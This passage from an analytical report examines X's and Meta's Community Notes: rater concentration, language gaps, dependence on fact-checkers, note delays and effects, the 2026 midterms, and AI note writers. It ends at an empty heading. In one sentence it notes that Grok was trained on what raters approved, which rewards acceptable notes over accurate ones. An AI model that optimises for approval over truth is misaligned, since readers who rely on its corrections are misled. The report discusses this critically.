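A small number of people give most of the ratings. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of raters gave 80 per cent of them. They also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody contributes equally and approaches 1 if one person does everything. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed at about that level. *Two Fault Lines* gives a slightly lower figure of 0.72, perhaps because it leaves out people with fewer than ten ratings. Even among the raters it includes, the most active 1 per cent gave 23 per cent of the ratings and the most active tenth gave 62 per cent. The top 1 per cent is about 10,700 people, who averaged about 4,600 ratings each.

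Busy raters also keep returning to the same accounts. In the data where the researchers knew the political side of each post's author, the number of different authors on whose posts a person had rated notes levelled off at around 430. It would have levelled off at around 970 if people had rated notes without regard to the author. Somebody who rates thousands of notes is therefore often concentrating on a few hundred accounts rather than sampling the whole site.

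The most active tenth of raters leaned more Republican than the others and fell into two more sharply separated camps. Nudo and colleagues inferred a rater's side from the ratings themselves, counting approval of a note that corrects a Republican as a sign of leaning Democratic and rejection as a sign of leaning Republican. A completely fair rater would therefore look like a Democrat if Republicans' posts were more often misleading. The sharper separation is also partly due to active raters having more ratings. A score based on only 30 ratings contains a lot of chance variation, which blurs the two camps together. A score based on 3,000 contains very little, so the camps look more distinct even if active raters are no more partisan than others. The Republican lean is harder to attribute to the way the study measured partisanship.

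When ratings are concentrated, many of the same people rate thousands of notes. If they share a blind spot, it affects all of those notes in the same direction, even if 50 different people rated each one.

When Nudo and colleagues reran X's code without the 10,000 most active raters, the new set of notes rated unhelpful had only a 69 per cent overlap with the original set. (The overlap is the number of notes in both sets divided by the number in either.) The paper describes these raters as about 0.007 per cent of the total, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is nearly 0.8 per cent. More importantly, judging by the figures in *Two Fault Lines*, they gave around a fifth of all the ratings. Deleting a fifth of the data would change the results of any system in which notes often score close to a threshold. A fairer test would compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of ratings at random.

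The rerun also let every note change status, whereas X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks. It therefore shows how much the scores depend on very active users, but probably overstates how much the public would notice if they left. The more immediate loss would be their work, because they do much of the checking that Rand feared nobody would do, and the system has few others to do it.

### Languages with few raters

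A shortage of volunteers matters most in languages that had few to begin with. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, sorted 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 by language. The notes were in 79 languages, but 62 per cent were in English, and five languages accounted for more than 90 per cent.

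| Language | People who wrote notes | Notes | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104,852 | 413,950 | 7.8% |
| Japanese | 11,494 | 58,776 | 11.6% |
| Turkish | 3,819 | 14,621 | 16.5% |
| Hebrew | 1,361 | 5,816 | 12.0% |
| Polish | 1,357 | 5,523 | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 896 | 2,269 | 7.3% |
| Serbian | 494 | 1,818 | 24.3% |

The number of speakers is a poor guide to participation. X opened the programme to Israel and several Arabic-speaking countries in the same month, yet there were more than twice as many notes in Hebrew as in Arabic. India is one of the countries that post most on X, but its main languages together account for fewer than 700 notes. This doesn't necessarily mean that Indians go without notes, since India joined only in April 2024 and many Indians presumably post and write notes in English.

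Success rates also vary widely, and not in line with size. X uses different scoring models for newer and non-English communities, which make it easier for a note to earn helpful status. Serbian's 24 per cent could therefore reflect good notes, agreeable raters or a lower threshold, and the figures alone don't show which. A lower threshold might let through more bad notes.

Among the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no notes rated helpful. This figure overstates the problem, because 34 of the 48 had ten notes or fewer, and at the English success rate a language with ten notes would have a 44 per cent chance of having none rated helpful. Errors in the software that identified the languages also affect the smallest groups most.

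For languages with more notes, *Two Fault Lines* tries to separate the effect of having few ratings from unequal treatment by the rule. X published 7.8 per cent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9 per cent of all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent, and only Hindi remained below the global rate. *Two Fault Lines* concludes that small languages need more raters, not a different rule. That is probably right, but visible notes attract more ratings, so adjusting for ratings partly adjusts for being published, which could hide some unequal treatment.

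### Relying on professional fact-checks

Volunteers can save much of the effort by linking to a professional fact-check. Estimates of how often they do so depend on what counts as a professional fact-check. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, examined 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5 per cent linked to one, counting those by newspapers' own fact-checking teams. Stewart and colleagues counted only organisations accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession, and found links in 3.2 per cent of notes across all languages. An earlier study found only 1.2 per cent, perhaps because it classified newspapers' fact-checks as "news".

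Notes with such links get better ratings. In Stewart and colleagues' data, 12.7 per cent of them were rated helpful, compared with 8.1 per cent of other notes, and they were about a third as likely to be rated unhelpful. The link itself may persuade raters or save them time. But professionals also tend to publish on claims they can settle, and a note on a claim with clear evidence would probably be rated well whatever it cited.

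Borenstein and colleagues found that 93 per cent of helpful notes contained no link to professional fact-checking, so their conclusion that high-quality notes cannot be produced independently of it is too sweeping. A note on a post that passes off an old photograph as new, for example, needs only a link to the original. The figures do miss some indirect dependence, though nobody knows how much, because a volunteer may read a fact-check, follow it to a government report and cite only the report.

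Notes rely more on fact-checks when the claims take more work to check. Notes on health, science and scams cited fact-checks more often than notes on technology or sport. Notes on posts that belonged to a larger story or conspiracy theory were about twice as likely to cite fact-checks as other sources. A volunteer can't investigate a whole conspiracy theory in a few sentences, but can link to someone else's investigation. If raters stay away from notes because they are difficult, a ready-made fact-check would also help most with these notes.

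Italian notes had the highest rate of such links among the larger languages, at 11.2 per cent, but the links made no visible difference to ratings. Of the 360 Italian notes with one, 6.9 per cent were rated helpful, compared with 8.0 per cent of Italian notes overall. That is 25 notes instead of an expected 29, a difference that could easily be chance. More than three quarters of the Italian notes with such links cited an organisation that writes mainly in another language. That might have put raters off, though more than half of the Japanese notes with such links did the same, and 25 per cent of those were rated helpful, over twice the usual rate for Japanese.

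Platforms that replace fact-checkers with volunteers may therefore be removing a source that the volunteers use. Stewart and colleagues cite a survey of fact-checking organisations for 2024, in which Meta was one of the organisations' two largest sources of income. After Meta announced that it would end its partnerships in the United States, 30 per cent of the organisations expected to publish less and 8 per cent thought they might close. Volunteers who write in larger languages would probably still have other fact-checks to cite. But 24 languages each have only one accredited organisation that writes mainly in that language. If it closed, volunteers would have to do the research themselves or link to a fact-check that many of their readers could not read.

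## How much false content gets a note, and how late

Proposed notes can stay hidden because too few people rate them or because the rule for showing them is demanding. Estimates of the shortfall depend on the denominator. Some studies use the share of proposed notes that become visible, and others use the share of posts with a proposed note that get a visible one. A few start with posts that someone outside the programme has already found to be false, which comes closest to measuring how much false content gets a note.

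### Notes, posts and false posts

Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, analysed the 1,175,837 notes from 2024 in X's public data and found that 8.3 per cent became visible (Poynter, 2025). *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the programme's first four years, up to January 2025. *Two Fault Lines*, whose data run into 2026, gives 10.9 per cent.

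Mohammadi and colleagues also found that 13.55 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note received a helpful one at some point. For posts known to be false, the best recent figure comes from *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published in Indicator, which covers digital deception. Mantzarlis looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on 20.5 per cent of those on X.

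Ranking these percentages would be misleading, because very different ones can describe the same performance. Suppose X carries 1,000 false posts, contributors write 480 notes on 300 of them, and 40 posts end up with one visible note each. Then 8.3 per cent of the notes are visible (40 of 480), 13.3 per cent of the posts with a proposed note have a visible one (40 of 300), and 4 per cent of all the false posts have a visible one (40 of 1,000). If contributors write another 480 notes on the same 300 posts and none becomes visible, the share of notes that are visible halves, although readers see the same corrections. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, but that alone doesn't mean fewer false posts get a visible note.

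Even the two figures from Mohammadi and colleagues count different things. Their data contain 1,614,743 notes on 1,016,673 posts, so 8.3 per cent is about 134,000 notes and 13.55 per cent is about 138,000 posts. Posts with a helpful note can't outnumber helpful notes, so the second figure probably includes posts whose note later lost its status. Many notes disappear this way. In the data Chuai and colleagues used to study vanishing notes, 10.0 per cent of 437,396 notes appeared at some point, but only 7.0 per cent stayed up. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports counts that put a published note on 10.5 per cent of about 1.28 million posts. This is lower than 13.55 per cent, perhaps because the counts leave out notes that had vanished.

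Many posts with a proposed note may not need one. The post with the most notes in Mohammadi and colleagues' data shows Donald Trump's police photograph with a campaign slogan, and none of its 90 notes earned helpful status. On 62 per cent of the posts that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues counted, at least one contributor had objected that no note was needed. Yet these posts were more likely to have a published note (13.9 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent of the others). Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suggest that the system rewards debate. A simpler explanation, which they also consider, is that a post seen by many contributors will attract both objections and enough ratings for a note to pass. Attention may also explain why *Asking Grok* (2026) found that 18.8 per cent of notes became visible when they were on posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, about.

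Nobody knows what share of all false posts get a note. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, point out that measuring it would take access to every post on X and a way to identify the misleading ones at scale. AFP's debunked posts are a convenient substitute, but they aren't a random sample. AFP presumably picks prominent claims that can be settled, and its articles give volunteers something to link to, so 20.5 per cent may be higher than the rate for false posts as a whole.

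### Where the time goes

A visible note may also come too late to matter much. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined notes written between January 2023 and May 2025 and found that a post received its first helpful note after a mean of 65.7 hours and a median of 15.3. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mean of 62.9 hours and a median of 18.1. Some notes arrive many days late and raise the means, so the medians describe a typical note better.

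Posts spread faster than notes appear. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, posts that eventually got a note took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half the reposts they got in their first 36 hours.

Much of the delay occurs before anyone writes a note. Notes that earn helpful status do so 21.7 hours after they are written, on average, according to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, which is only a third of the 65.7-hour delay. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the median time to the first note was 10.4 hours and that raters then took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. They never reached one on 87.9 per cent of the notes. *Better with Experience* (2026), which also studied health notes, points out that writing notes faster, for instance with AI, would not shorten the wait for a verdict.

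Individual users object to misleading posts much sooner than notes appear. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues of over 2.2 million posts, in which 99.3 per cent of misleading posts received debunking replies within two hours, while notes took an average of 24.29 hours to appear. The comparison makes replies look better than they are, because anyone can post one without persuading anybody else, and accurate posts on popular accounts presumably attract hostile replies just as quickly. But it suggests that people often notice a problem hours before a note appears.

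### What a late note can still prevent

To measure a note's effect, researchers must estimate how far the post would have spread without it. Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts between March and June 2023, recording their reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. Of these, 6,757 received a visible note. For each one, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts that had a proposed note but never a visible one. They chose the weights so that the average matched the post's history until its note appeared, then compared the two from then on.

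Over the next 48 hours, the noted posts gained 46.1 per cent fewer reposts than their controls, 44.1 per cent fewer likes, 21.9 per cent fewer replies and 13.5 per cent fewer views. The controls, which never got a visible note, might have been less misleading to begin with, but the results hardly changed when the researchers used only those whose notes had scored well.

The 46 per cent applies only to reposts that had not yet happened. By the researchers' estimate, the average noted post would have had 2,234 reposts without the note. It actually had 1,975, so the note prevented 259. If 259 is 46.1 per cent of the reposts still to come, there must have been about 562 of those, and the other 1,672 had happened before the note appeared. In general,

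cut in total reposts = cut in later reposts × share of reposts still to come

which here is 46.1% × 25.2%, or 11.6 per cent.

Slaughter and colleagues also divided the noted posts into four equal groups by how quickly the note appeared. The third column below is calculated from the other two percentages.

| Note appeared after | Cut in later reposts | Share still to come | Cut in total reposts | Reposts prevented per post |
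|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% | 673 |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% | 285 |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% | 95 |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The fastest quarter of notes accounted for nearly two thirds of the reposts that notes prevented. The slowest quarter had no measurable effect on reposts, and the posts they were attached to gained 13.6 per cent more views and 27.0 per cent more replies than expected, perhaps because a note draws attention to a post that people had stopped reading. Posts that get a note quickly may differ from others in ways that also make notes more effective, so speed may not explain all of the difference between the groups. But the fall in the third column is a matter of arithmetic, and better-worded notes could not change it.

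However, a note can do some good even when it hardly reduces reposts. The average noted post had 2.73 million views, and by the same arithmetic roughly a million of them came after the note appeared. Those viewers could see the correction, and Twitter's own surveys found that notes make readers less likely to agree with a misleading post.

The data are also from 2023. X has since sped up its software and begun automatically attaching notes to other posts with the same image or link, so notes may now prevent more of the spread of false content.

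Chuai and colleagues studied a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024, and found larger effects. They matched posts with visible notes to similar posts without them, and compared how the two groups' reposts changed around the time the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2 per cent, but had less effect on political posts and posts from accounts with many followers. Total reposts over 36 hours fell by only 14.9 per cent. That figure seems to be an average of the percentages for individual posts, so a post with few reposts counts as much as a popular one. The average post had 1,792 reposts instead of a predicted 2,222, a fall of 19 per cent.

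The 14.9 per cent reduction that Chuai and colleagues call a "system-wide effect" covers only posts that received a visible note. To estimate the effect on false posts in general, we have to multiply it by the share that get a note. If a fifth of AFP's debunked posts get one, each note cuts a post's total spread by 14.9 per cent, and all the posts are equally popular, then notes reduce the spread of the whole group by about 3 per cent. Doubling the share of posts with notes would raise this to about 6 per cent. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes shown two hours after posting would have cut total reposts by 52.3 per cent, which at the present coverage would reduce the whole group's spread by nearly 11 per cent.

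Speed therefore looks more valuable than coverage, but the first note on a health post typically takes ten hours, far longer than the two-hour target. Deciding on each note after fewer ratings would save some time but lead to more mistakes.

### Authors who delete their posts

A note can also lead the author to delete the post, which stops its spread. Chuai and colleagues found that a visible note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues reported that authors deleted 17.3 per cent of posts with a visible note and 9.8 per cent of those without.

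INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026) describes a study by Gao, Zhang and Rui that compared posts whose notes barely reached the threshold for display with posts whose notes barely missed it. People were significantly more likely to retract their posts when the note was visible. Because the two groups of posts should be alike in most other respects, this comparison better addresses the possibility that people who attract visible notes are readier to delete their posts. It is good evidence that the note itself causes deletions, at least for notes close to the threshold.

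Deletion also distorts the coverage figures, because X removes deleted posts from its public data, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. If users deleted their posts at the rates above, the true share of posts that ever received a helpful note would be about 14.6 per cent, not 13.55 per cent.

### The 2026 midterms

Elections are a hard case for the bridging rule because the two sides have opposite interests in what people believe. On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the company NewsGuard said X's programme had "failed to flag 93.1% of false claims" about the elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 of the posts NewsGuard had identified carried notes. If those 13 posts were the remaining 6.9 per cent, the sample contained about 188 posts.

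The percentage therefore refers to posts, not claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) presents it as a share of claims in its headline, but adds that the posts spreading 23 of 27 false claims went unflagged, a failure rate of 85 per cent by claim.

It is unclear how NewsGuard chose the posts. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that the company's election tracker listed 382 appearances of the 27 claims on 12 platforms, 55 per cent of them on X. That would be about 210, which doesn't match a sample of 188, and AFP's report on the finding gave neither a sample size nor a method. NewsGuard also sells ratings of news sources and services for tracking false claims, according to the site that hosts its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*, so it has a commercial interest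 in finding that platforms' own checks fail. Anyone can see whether a post has a note, so this doesn't make the count wrong, but a different choice of posts could have given a noticeably different percentage.

According to NewsGuard, Elon Musk promoted at least four false claims about the midterms, and none of those posts carried a note.

The 93.1 per cent figure doesn't show whether contributors failed to write notes or raters failed to agree on them. In at least one case, the raters failed to agree. In June 2026 a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote about fifty notes correcting this easily disproved claim, but none became visible.

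The 2026 figure of 7 per cent may not be comparable with an earlier one for the 2024 election. Fortune (2024) reported a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that accurate notes were not displayed on 209 of 283 misleading posts about that election, or 74 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent with a note. But the wording suggests that the group looked at posts for which somebody had already written an accurate note, which would make the two samples very different. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the same report as finding that 74 per cent of accurate notes went unseen, which is a different claim.

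### Meta's programme

The midterms were also the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the country with volunteers. Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 visible notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. Meta publishes far less data than X, only a page that links to about 40 recent notes, but Mantzarlis found a fuller feed behind that page. He collected an average of 210 notes a day, and Meta told him the average was 240, so he probably captured most of the notes.

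About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, were about US politics. Mantzarlis used an AI model to sort the notes and agreed with it on 90 per cent of those he checked by hand. If the model misjudged one in ten of both the political and the other notes, the true share would be nearer a fifth, because there were more non-political notes to mislabel. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context. The collection can't be used to calculate what share of false posts get a note, because the feed leaves out notes that raters did not approve and nobody has counted the false posts on these platforms.

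Mantzarlis found in a September analysis that only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, about a seventh of the rate on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York. Meta answered that its programme is much newer than X's and labels twice as many posts a day as its fact-checkers used to.

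Both sides may be right, since a programme can label many posts and still miss nearly all of those that AFP checks. AFP's list includes only posts its professionals checked, so they automatically get a perfect score, and the 3.0 per cent measures how far the volunteers' choice of posts overlaps with theirs. Mohammadi and colleagues cite evidence from X that contributors prefer posts by accounts with large followings, whereas experts more often check smaller accounts. Some volunteers on Instagram may therefore be correcting false posts that AFP never looked at. Still, AFP had found the posts on its list to be false, and almost none carried a correction from the volunteers.

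Meta's claim about volume is harder to assess. In its announcement, the company compared the number of notes with the number of "independent fact-checks", while its spokesperson compared numbers of labelled posts. These comparisons could give different results, because one fact-check could put labels on many posts that repeat the same claim. And if many notes are opinions or unnecessary context, doubling the number of notes may not double the number of corrections.

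Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, has advised against replacing fact-checking with notes. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) quotes its statement of 10 September, the day after Meta announced its test in Latin America. The board said that notes often rely on fact-checking themselves and urged Meta "not to consider community notes a direct replacement". It had earlier warned of harm to human rights in polarised countries and during tense elections. The report came from AFP, which has a stake in the outcome because it takes part in Meta's fact-checking programme in Latin America. The advice is still sound if volunteers and professionals mostly correct different posts, because notes would then miss most of the posts that fact-checkers correct.

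### How much professionals cover

Professional fact-checkers also miss a great deal. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories that circulated on Twitter around the 2022 midterms. They found at least one for 63 of the stories, or 47 per cent. Even among the most viral stories, the share was only 54 per cent. Coverage varied more by type of claim. Fact-checkers covered all 9 stories about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about people being prevented from voting.

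By comparison, notes appeared for only 4 of NewsGuard's 27 claims in 2026. This favours the professionals, because a story counted as covered if there was one article about it anywhere on the web, whereas a note had to appear on a post in NewsGuard's sample. Few people on Twitter would have seen the articles, since fact-checks made up less than 1.2 per cent of the posts about these stories and users shared them almost entirely within their own political camp.

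Meta's old programme attached fact-checks to posts, but not reliably. Columbia Journalism Review examined five days around Trump's COVID diagnosis in 2020, during which Facebook's partners debunked more than 70 claims. It found over 1,100 posts on Facebook and Instagram that repeated those claims, and fewer than half had a label. That may still be far better than the current rate of 3.0 per cent for notes on Instagram, though the magazine's sample included copies of debunked posts, which are harder to catch than the posts that AFP checked directly.

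The median fact-check in 2022 came four days after a story first appeared, while a typical note takes 15 to 18 hours, so notes look five or six times faster. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues call the two delays comparable, but they compare the mean for notes, which a few very late ones inflate, with a figure of up to four days for professionals. Notes also look faster partly because their delay is measured from the post they correct, whereas a fact-check's delay is measured from the story's first appearance, so a note that appears within an hour on a post repeating a week-old rumour counts as fast.

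On average, people had shared 79 per cent of the posts about a story by the time fact-checkers published. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, the average noted post had received about 85 per cent of its reposts (1,672 of 1,975) before its note appeared. Notes appear sooner than fact-checks, but a single post also stops spreading sooner than a story does, so both kinds of correction come after most of the spread.

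Professional coverage is more likely to shrink than to grow. In *2026 census*, the annual count by the Duke Reporters' Lab, Ryan (2026) found 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten started in 2025, and more than 30 stopped publishing.

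## AI systems as writers and advisers in the crowd

Much of the delay in Community Notes occurs before anybody writes a note, and a computer program can write one in minutes. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect such programs to Community Notes, where contributors rate the programs' notes alongside those of human volunteers. AI chatbots also influence the crowd, because many people who doubt a post now ask one whether it is true.

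### What the software does and what people still do

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how the system works. All six of them work on Community Notes for X. An AI-written note goes through these steps:

1. X supplies a list of posts on which users have requested a note, or which they have questioned in some other way, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true.
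2. The program picks a post, searches for evidence, and either drafts a note or decides that the post doesn't need one.
3. It submits the note, which X labels as AI-written.
4. Human contributors rate the note, and the usual bridging rule determines whether the public sees it. Programs cannot rate.

A new program must first pass a test on 50 notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, at least 98 per cent must be free of abuse, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will approve. After that, its daily allowance of notes depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500.

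The most active AI writer is X's own Community Writer. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a visible note, two versions of Grok draft notes for them, and other models reject the weaker drafts. In June 2026 this process produced about 240,000 drafts, 40,000 submissions and 3,600 visible notes. Another model checks the ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after only three ratings if it looks likely to fail. People's ratings still determine which notes appear, but software increasingly controls which notes they can rate and for how long.

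X also trained one of the two versions of Grok on data about what raters had found helpful. This teaches it to write notes that raters will accept, which is not quite the same as writing accurate ones.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own note-writing program on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered the evidence, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether to write a note and, if so, wrote it. The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts.

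| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Earned helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Earned unhelpful status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Helpful, among notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Helpful, among notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Human notes earned helpful status more often overall, probably because they had a head start. X showed a post to the program only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. The scoring formula also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. The gap almost disappears in the last two rows of the table, which allow for these differences.

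Ratings by people who saw both an AI note and a human note on the same post suggest that the AI notes were about as good as the human ones. The two ratings were equal in 71.0 per cent of comparisons, while the AI note did better in 15.8 per cent and the human note in 13.2 per cent. When every post counts equally, the AI note had the higher helpfulness score in only 46.4 per cent of comparisons. Li and Bakker conclude that the AI notes were better. On average, raters of all political leanings found more of the AI notes helpful: 80 per cent, compared with 68 per cent of human notes, for raters on the left, 90 and 77 per cent for those in the centre, and 73 and 67 per cent for those on the right. But these averages include posts on which only the AI wrote a note.

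These figures measure approval, not accuracy. Raters who had objections called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often (24.0 per cent for AI notes and 22.6 per cent for human ones). They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6 per cent, compared with 25.7 per cent for human notes), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

The R Street Institute reports a much larger advantage for AI. In its seven months of data, 18.0 per cent of 31,464 AI notes earned helpful status, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. However, about 18 per cent of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and X never displays such notes (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). Excluding them raises the human rate to about 11 per cent.

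The choice of posts probably explains much of the remaining gap. AI writers work from lists of posts where users want a note, while volunteers can write about any post. In Li and Bakker's data, human notes on posts from those lists succeeded 18.0 per cent of the time, the same rate that R Street Institute found for AI notes.

### Which shortage the programs relieve

The programs relieve the shortage of writers. In June 2026, posts reached X's largest list for AI writers a median of about three hours after publication, and some arrived within ten minutes. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time. But AI notes wait for raters about as long as human notes do. Among notes that reached a verdict in R Street Institute's data, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes.

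AI writers need fewer ratings than human writers for each note that becomes visible, although the extra notes do not bring in more raters. R Street Institute's totals give about 55 ratings per AI note and 81 per human note. For each note that became visible, there were 304 ratings of AI notes and 908 of human notes. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all notes and 52 per cent of the visible ones, but received only 22 per cent of the ratings. Per rating, it therefore produced nearly four times as many visible notes as all other writers combined.

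Some of this saving comes from withdrawing failing notes early, and some from choosing posts on which raters are likely to agree. The model that picks posts discards 83 per cent of those on the largest list, including about a quarter of the ones on which a human-written note became visible. Raters already tend to avoid claims that are hard to check, and a model that picks posts whose notes are likely to be approved will probably skip those claims too.

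DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an article written with the publication Indicator, reports that 88 per cent of all notes are still waiting for more ratings, a share that has hardly changed in three years. Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of such notes had fewer than ten ratings, and ten is effectively the minimum for helpful status. The rest had at least ten, so a shortage of raters may not be what keeps them hidden.

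R Street Institute estimated that 6,193 (88 per cent) of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would become visible if enough people rated them. This is probably far too optimistic. The institute assumed that neglected notes would do as well as those that had received a verdict, but a note receives a verdict only if raters notice it and largely agree about it. Of Li and Bakker's AI notes with at least 50 ratings, 29 per cent earned helpful status. That figure includes notes that divided the two political camps, which R Street Institute excluded, but the difference is still very large.

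Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes becoming visible each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026, and they describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. This is mostly right, although writers other than X's own accounts produced roughly a sixth fewer visible notes than before. According to DiResta, X's accounts wrote 55 per cent of the notes that became visible in September 2026. For every 100 visible notes a year earlier, X's accounts therefore wrote about 102 and everyone else about 84. Some volunteers may have stopped writing because an AI note was already there, though interest could also have declined for other reasons.

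### Drafts that people help to revise

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which people and software write together. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The software then decides whether to write a new version and which suggestions to use. The note becomes final after two weeks without a change.

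*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes written by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts.

| | Collaborative | AI only | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |
| Mean number of raters | 25.7 | 33.1 | 75.6 |
| Earned helpful status | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |

If the 1.8 per cent counts every version as a separate note, up to 3.3 per cent of the posts could have had a successful note, which is still very low. The shortage of raters is a likely cause. X treats each version as a new note, so its ratings start from zero, and only 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. The format takes more of each contributor's time, which was already scarce.

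The suggestions seem to affect the notes. About 40 per cent of the suggestions disputed a claim, and 21 per cent were about whether the post needed a note. The software adopted 38 per cent of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only about 1 per cent of those that expressed personal values.

Helpfulness scores rose between the first and last versions. De and colleagues attribute the rise to human feedback, but part of it may be chance. The software replaces a draft more readily after poor ratings, and a draft with an unluckily low score would tend to do better with new raters even if it were unchanged. X could separate the two effects by asking new raters to rescore some of the unrevised drafts.

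About three quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note, so collaborative notes add some coverage even with a low success rate. A simple change, such as carrying ratings over from one version of a note to the next, might raise that rate.

### Who runs the programs

AI writers took over much of the note-writing within a year. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes that became visible each day. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent in the first three weeks of May 2026. It believed their operators were hobbyists and researchers, and R Street Institute also described the most productive AI writers as small-scale operators.

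Six accounts run by X wrote more than 90 per cent of all AI notes in September, as DiResta and her co-authors worked out after Miller and colleagues published their paper and the program's code. About 9 per cent of these accounts' notes earn helpful status, counting the ones they delete. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific volunteers.

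X's advantage is therefore mainly scale and access. Miller and colleagues point out that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everybody else's programs, with the same limits. But X's engineers have free access to Grok and to posts on X, which are among the most common sources for notes. Outsiders would have to pay for both, and few could afford to write 240,000 drafts a month.

Miller and colleagues also stress that users, not the company, control which notes appear. Raters do make the final decision, but they can choose only among the proposed notes, and the company now proposes a large share of them. Having one system write so many notes also makes them more likely to share the same errors, because a blind spot in the Community Writer could affect every subject it writes about, while thousands of volunteers have different blind spots.

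DiResta has also built a note writer for the US midterm elections, and approves each note before the program submits it. She writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) that the program has trouble reaching good sources. State and local government websites often block automated visitors. Election officials may explain an incident on Facebook or X, where a person can read the explanation but the program often can't. It then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere.

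New rumours are even harder, because someone with local knowledge has to find out what happened, and on election day the officials who could do so are busy running the election. A good note also doesn't guarantee agreement. AI writers wrote some of the unsuccessful notes on the rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes.

### Asking Grok directly

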